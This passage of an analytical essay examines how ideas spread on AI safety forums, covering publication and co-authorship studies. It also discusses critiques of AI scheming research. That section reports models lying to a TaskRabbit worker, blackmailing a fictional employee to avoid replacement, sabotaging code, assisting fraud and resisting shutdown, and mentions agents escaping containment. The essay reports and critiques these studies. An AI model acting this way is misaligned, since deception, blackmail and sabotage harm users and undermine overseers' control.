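Lack of time and career credit affects worried and skeptical researchers alike. A commenter on Krueger's post warned that people who publish only on LessWrong get fewer citations and risk having their ideas stolen, but this applies to both groups. These obstacles also don't keep researchers out of informal debate in general. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organization FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell argued on Twitter for five days.

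Time can still matter more to skeptics if they get less in return for it. Suppose a careful comment takes an hour to write and draws one reply. A commenter who finds half the replies useful needs two hours to get a useful one, while a commenter who finds a tenth useful needs ten. Shah's account fits this, because he expected little from critics with viewpoint X but would have felt obliged to answer them.

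Admission rules can't explain much outside the Alignment Forum, since anyone can join LessWrong. Jargon is an obstacle, and Hadfield-Menell remembers digging through a "weird jargon-y literature" as a student. But he learned it and still stayed away. In Field's survey, unfamiliarity with safety terms was only weakly related to skepticism. Jargon probably deters casual visitors more than it does determined critics.

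Disagreement and distrust better explain the difference between the two groups, and the best-informed witnesses also describe them. Researchers who consider existential risk far-fetched may stay away simply because they don't want to spend their free time discussing a danger they don't believe in. This selection effect would keep most skeptics away even from a forum that welcomed them, so their absence alone doesn't show that users treat them badly. The economist's story, if accurate, is the only one here in which a newcomer posted an optimistic result, met a bad reception and left.

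### Changes by 2026

Safety research has spread well beyond the people Dai met at the retreat. Companies and nonprofits now do much of it, and Saphra noted that universities have become interested too. Some of the habits Krueger criticized have also changed. About two years after his post, a commenter reported "significant movement" toward clearer writing and academic publication.

Nobody in these discussions gives figures on how many of the newer researchers are skeptics and how many share the forums' priors. Training programs probably bring in many who share those priors, since donors linked to effective altruism fund programs such as MATS. But other newcomers may have no strong opinion on existential risk. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability attracts academics partly because students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza".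 Such researchers could bring new methods and higher standards of evidence to the forums without adding much skepticism about existential risk.

Company employees have another reason to keep quiet. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish and post online around 2022. A former OpenAI researcher said the company required much less support for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If so, OpenAI's rules hold back worried employees more than optimistic ones, and company researchers' absence from the forums would not mean they are skeptical.

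Researchers who dislike the forums also have more places to publish. Hadfield-Menell mentioned during the dispute that he had just run an AI alignment track with double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. People who disagree most with forum readers have the most reason to choose such venues. Forum authors could therefore become more alike even as the field becomes more varied.

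## Studies of which ideas spread

To find out whether a forum's audience changes which ideas spread, researchers have to track both the ideas and the readers. They also need a measure of each idea's merit that doesn't depend on its popularity. Without one, they can't tell an idea that spread because it was good from a weak one that spread because it suited the audience. No study of the forums appears to have such a measure. Descriptions of the community, publication records and a few well-documented disputes each supply part of the answer.

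### How the community passes on ideas

In a 2024 paper on field-building and the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy center where they worked together, they examined four "sites": online community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

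The paper uses a descriptive method, tracing where the community's main ideas came from and how people at each site develop them and pass them on. It opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, discovers the forums, and decides on a career in AI safety. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the forums in the evenings. On this account, people use the same forums to enter the field, plan their careers and keep up with research, so an idea that does well there can reach AI companies without outside review.

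Ahmed and colleagues treat prize competitions as another way of spreading ideas. They also stress the role of money, particularly the grants that the FTX Future Fund made in 2022 before its parent cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. A sponsor who picks the question and the judges can steer research toward its own assumptions, but it can also pay for dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for the best challenges to its own views on AI, and the winning essays were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges were. Someone from the organization then told an EA Forum user that the essays had not collectively changed the judges' views much. This may be because the essays were unconvincing or because the judges were hard to convince. We could tell which if the judges had written down their probabilities beforehand and outside specialists had rated the same essays.

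A descriptive study can't show that the forums changed what anyone believed. The imagined student might have worried about AI before finding the forums, and might have taken the same job without them. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, so their paper doesn't show whether the AI ethics community, for example, recruits and rewards people in much the same way.

### What publication data can show

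Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with 707 papers from the preprint site arXiv. An algorithm grouped the texts into five clusters by similarity, with no categories set in advance. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, and a few authors were especially prolific.

The split fits both the complaint that forum readers favor speculation and the karma data, in which hypothetical posts did better on LessWrong than factual ones. But authors also choose a venue to suit the work. They can submit an experiment to a conference, but have few places other than a forum to publish a partly developed theory. The analysis covers what authors wrote and doesn't measure which ideas readers took up. It also leaves out ideas that nobody in the field thought worth writing about.

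In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers with people in their own field. AI ethics is a neighboring field concerned mainly with present harms such as bias. From 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on either subject. They linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent of ties joined two people in the same field. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5 percent were with another safety author, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2 percent were with another ethics author.

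If people formed ties without regard to group, two groups of about equal size would still have about half their ties inside a group, so the observed 83% is roughly 33 percentage points above that baseline.

Some of that excess probably comes from how the study labeled authors. More than half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields, but Roytburg and Miller appear to have assigned each of them to one field, since the three percentages are consistent with there being only two groups. A paper's topic counts toward the label of everyone who wrote it, so a researcher with two papers may be placed in the safety group because of a collaboration that the study then counts as a tie within safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling breaks this link between labels and shared papers, so the test underestimates how much clustering would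 occur by chance.

They also found that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the field labels are shuffled at random, so the network would depend on its hubs wherever the boundary lay. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled.

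Scientists normally cluster by subject, because they write papers with people who know the same methods. Roytburg and Miller did not apply their procedure to another pair of neighboring fields, such as machine translation and speech recognition, so they cannot show that safety researchers are unusually closed. If 80 percent of ties in those fields also stayed inside one field, the safety figure would be unremarkable. The study also excluded preprints and forum posts, so its safety authors are people who publish at conferences, the part of the field that depends least on LessWrong.

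*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports a larger figure. It used a language model to classify 3,536 safety and ethics papers, including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and researchers, by how they dealt with the other field. The model classified 95.4 percent as "disengagement". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never addresses the other field. Most papers on a narrow technical problem would get that score whatever their authors thought. Among the 163 exceptions, safety papers more often built connections between the fields and ethics papers more often attacked the other side, which counts against the view that safety researchers are the ones who shut others out.

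Part of the gap also comes from how people define AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that people often treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to the field, although this research also aims to prevent harm from AI. None of these studies tracks the ideas of skeptical machine-learning researchers, who are a different group from ethics researchers.

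Data for a better study is becoming available. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of safety papers whose maker was working on adding forum posts. *AI discourse analyzed* describes text collected from LessWrong, the EA Forum, Twitter and Substack, and ranks the websites that people linked to most. With such data, a researcher could date an idea's first appearance in a paper and on a forum, measure how long ideas took to move in each direction, and compare the delay with the delay between two other research communities.

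### Scheming and the chimpanzees

In 2025 twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticized research on AI scheming, one of the field's most prominent topics. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares experiments on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers lived with their animals, wrote down the most impressive signs and believed they had found language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented a chimpanzee's exchanges with its trainers, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without knowing it. After he published, funders withdrew.

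Summerfield and colleagues found four similar faults in research on scheming:

- Many claims rest on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker from the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to block bots. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.
- Many studies lack a hypothesis or a proper control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The model may simply have been following instructions.
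- The theory is weak. A model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying a shutdown command sounds menacing, but it might waver in the same way between two desserts if its instructions conflicted.
- Researchers overinterpret what they see. A study of cheating at chess counted some merely unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game.

They then offered a social explanation. They wrote that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expected very advanced AI soon, which created a constant risk of groupthink. They gave no count of the overlap and did not test whether authors outside the community made fewer of these mistakes. They added that not every paper had these faults, and that they wanted better evidence because they took the risks seriously.

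The most detailed reply came from a member of the community, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on several of the criticized papers. He wrote on LessWrong that he was glad the critique existed and largely accepted its first three points. He agreed that a claim about how often models misbehave needs a control condition, because anyone can get a model to misbehave by telling it to. He made an exception for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find failures. If a developer says that a model always follows its rules, one counterexample refutes the claim without a control condition. Hubinger rejected the complaint about describing models as having beliefs and goals. He argued that even if a model is only playing a character, users deal with that character, so its goals matter.

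Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that others defended particular studies. Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research felt that the critics had grouped his work with weaker papers, although they had praised its control condition. Aengus Lynch, the lead author of an experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said his team had deliberately closed off the harmless options to produce a shocking demonstration, although the model could still have accepted being replaced.

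Skeptical audiences also pick out the ideas that suit them. Outside the field, the critique appealed to people who already doubted the research. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said it showed that the tests were designed to grab headlines, which Summerfield and colleagues had not said.

The four faults the critics identify are well documented, but their explanation, groupthink, is less certain. Transformer also describes a review of 445 AI evaluations on many subjects, in which the Oxford researcher Harry Mayne and his colleagues found that papers often fail to define what they measure and claim more than their evidence supports. If such mistakes are common throughout AI research, the cause may be a lack of training in experimental design. Sören Mindermann, another author of the blackmail study, would like machine-learning researchers to have more of this training. To test the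 two explanations, methodologists could rate scheming papers and other AI evaluations from the same months without seeing their authors or conclusions. Groupthink would be the better explanation if the scheming papers had worse methods, or if forum readers praised them regardless of the ratings.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) provides related data on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. However, a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own results. One person classified all ten papers, and the study included no mainstream papers for comparison.

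Work on scheming has continued, with some of the critics' colleagues taking part. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the UK institute, report further experimental failures, including models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. On LessWrong, *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues against reporting a single number for scheming on its own, because the cheap automated measures fail in ways that only someone reading the transcripts will notice. The methodological criticism therefore spread among forum users. The danger also looks less speculative than it did in 2025, now that AI agents have escaped containment and hacked websites, as Aaronson noted. Those events are evidence against the idea that only groupthink kept researchers interested in the subject, though they don't fix the early experiments.

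### Rediscovered methods

Language-processing researchers, as noted earlier, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent known methods. A documented case would be unusually good evidence of what besides merit helps an idea spread. Suppose forum users ignore a method that academics publish in 2018, then celebrate it when one of their own proposes it in 2022. The method's merit is the same both times, so the difference must come from its source, presentation or timing. Timing might matter a great deal, since a method can be useless until someone builds a model large enough to need it.

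The complaint, as Transformer reports it, includes no such case with names and dates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that subfields working in parallel may rediscover each other's concepts without citing them, but they give no count. Researchers could check by asking the complainants for a list of earlier papers and the later work that repeated them, then recording whether the later authors cited the originals and when readers pointed out the overlap. They would also need a similar list for another fast-growing subfield, because any field that takes in hundreds of beginners a year will repeat old work. The forums are not to blame if interpretability researchers trained at universities repeat old work just as often.

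In December 2025, Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was in effect pulling back from some of its interpretability work. That was one company's decision, but it shows that a line of research can lose support among insiders who had favored it.

### A dissenting post that won votes

Forum users have themselves argued about which ideas spread. In one LessWrong thread, an anonymous critic wrote that people get much further on the site by promoting worries about AI than by dismissing them. Another user cited as a counterexample a post offering a public bet to anyone who expected advanced AI soon. It had earned more than three times as much karma as any other post published that day.

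The example refutes the strongest version of the complaint, that readers bury whatever they disagree with. Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky was also well received. The post is weaker evidence that all dissent gets a fair hearing, because it disputed how soon advanced AI would arrive, which readers already disagreed about. Someone can expect AI to arrive late and still think it very dangerous. The post's form also suited the site, where people admire those who state probabilities and bet on them. An outsider who made an equally good argument without a bet might have been received less well.

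The votes also don't show that readers judged the argument well. Most forecasters have since underestimated AI progress, so the people who expected a long wait have been less accurate than those they challenged. The post's high karma is evidence that readers tolerated the challenge, but showing that it persuaded them would require their stated timelines from before and after the post. A fair sample would include every post that challenged short timelines that year, along with each author's earlier karma, rather than only the one that somebody remembered.

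Another user in the thread argued that academics have more reason to conform than forum users do, because nobody makes a living from karma. That was a fair point about a hobby site, but it is less convincing now that people use the forums to find jobs and funding in AI safety, as Ahmed and colleagues describe.

### Tribes, sensation and trapped priors

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. In the comments on a LessWrong post that called the title reasonable, users discussed why debates about such claims go badly on the site. One commenter, who was more optimistic about AI than many users, distinguished three faults that critics usually lump together.

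Tribal voting means supporting a text because of the side it is on, and sensationalism means rewarding whatever is most dramatic. The commenter had first blamed sensationalism, but on reflection considered a third fault more important, which they called a "trapped prior". Someone with an ordinary strong prior still shifts their view a little with each new argument, whereas a trapped prior makes people process new arguments in a way that keeps their view from shifting at all, even if they feel no loyalty to a side.

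The commenter explained how this could happen to careful people. Nearly every argument has gaps in its logic. Readers look for and find the gaps in arguments for conclusions they think are wrong, but pass over similar gaps in arguments for conclusions they accept. If they do notice a gap on their own side, they know how to fill it, though the same gap would look fatal on the other side. The commenter's example was a magazine review that wrongly said the book's case depended on AI suddenly improving itself. A reader sympathetic to the review could turn this into a reasonable objection, that the authors' confidence is hard to justify without such a jump. A reader who agreed with the book would probably note the error and stop there.

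Small distortions of this kind add up. The reader in the earlier example, who started at 1 percent, needed five arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3 to pass 50 percent. If hunting for flaws makes the reader give each argument a ratio of only 1.2, the same five arguments raise their estimate to about 2.5 percent, and they would need 26 to pass 50 percent. This applies equally to skeptics and LessWrong users reading each other's work, and the commenter accused authors in both groups of it.

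The three faults call for different remedies. Hiding authors' names might reduce tribal voting, but it would not affect readers who object to a post's conclusion. For trapped priors, the commenter suggested giving optimists a say in which posts the moderators feature, because the commenter thought those choices were systematically biased. The commenter also admired how academics give weight to people's opinions mainly within their own specialty and require set kinds of evidence before treating a claim as established. Another user strongly disagreed with the evidence requirement, arguing that peer review catches fewer errors than people think and that science advances more by promoting its best theories than by suppressing its worst. For tribalism and sensationalism, the first commenter was willing to consider abolishing karma.

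All of this is one experienced user's opinion, not a measured result, but an experiment could test it. Researchers would write short arguments with the same logical gap and vary three things: whether the conclusion is that AI is dangerous or safe, whether the tone is dramatic or flat, and whether the author is on the reader's side, on the other side, or unnamed. They would then ask forum users and skeptical machine-learning researchers to rate each text and list its flaws. If ratings depend on the author's side, readers are being tribal. If dramatic versions get higher ratings whatever they conclude, readers are responding to sensationalism. If readers find the gap mainly in texts whose conclusions they reject, even when the tone is flat and the author is unnamed, their priors are affecting how they read the argument.
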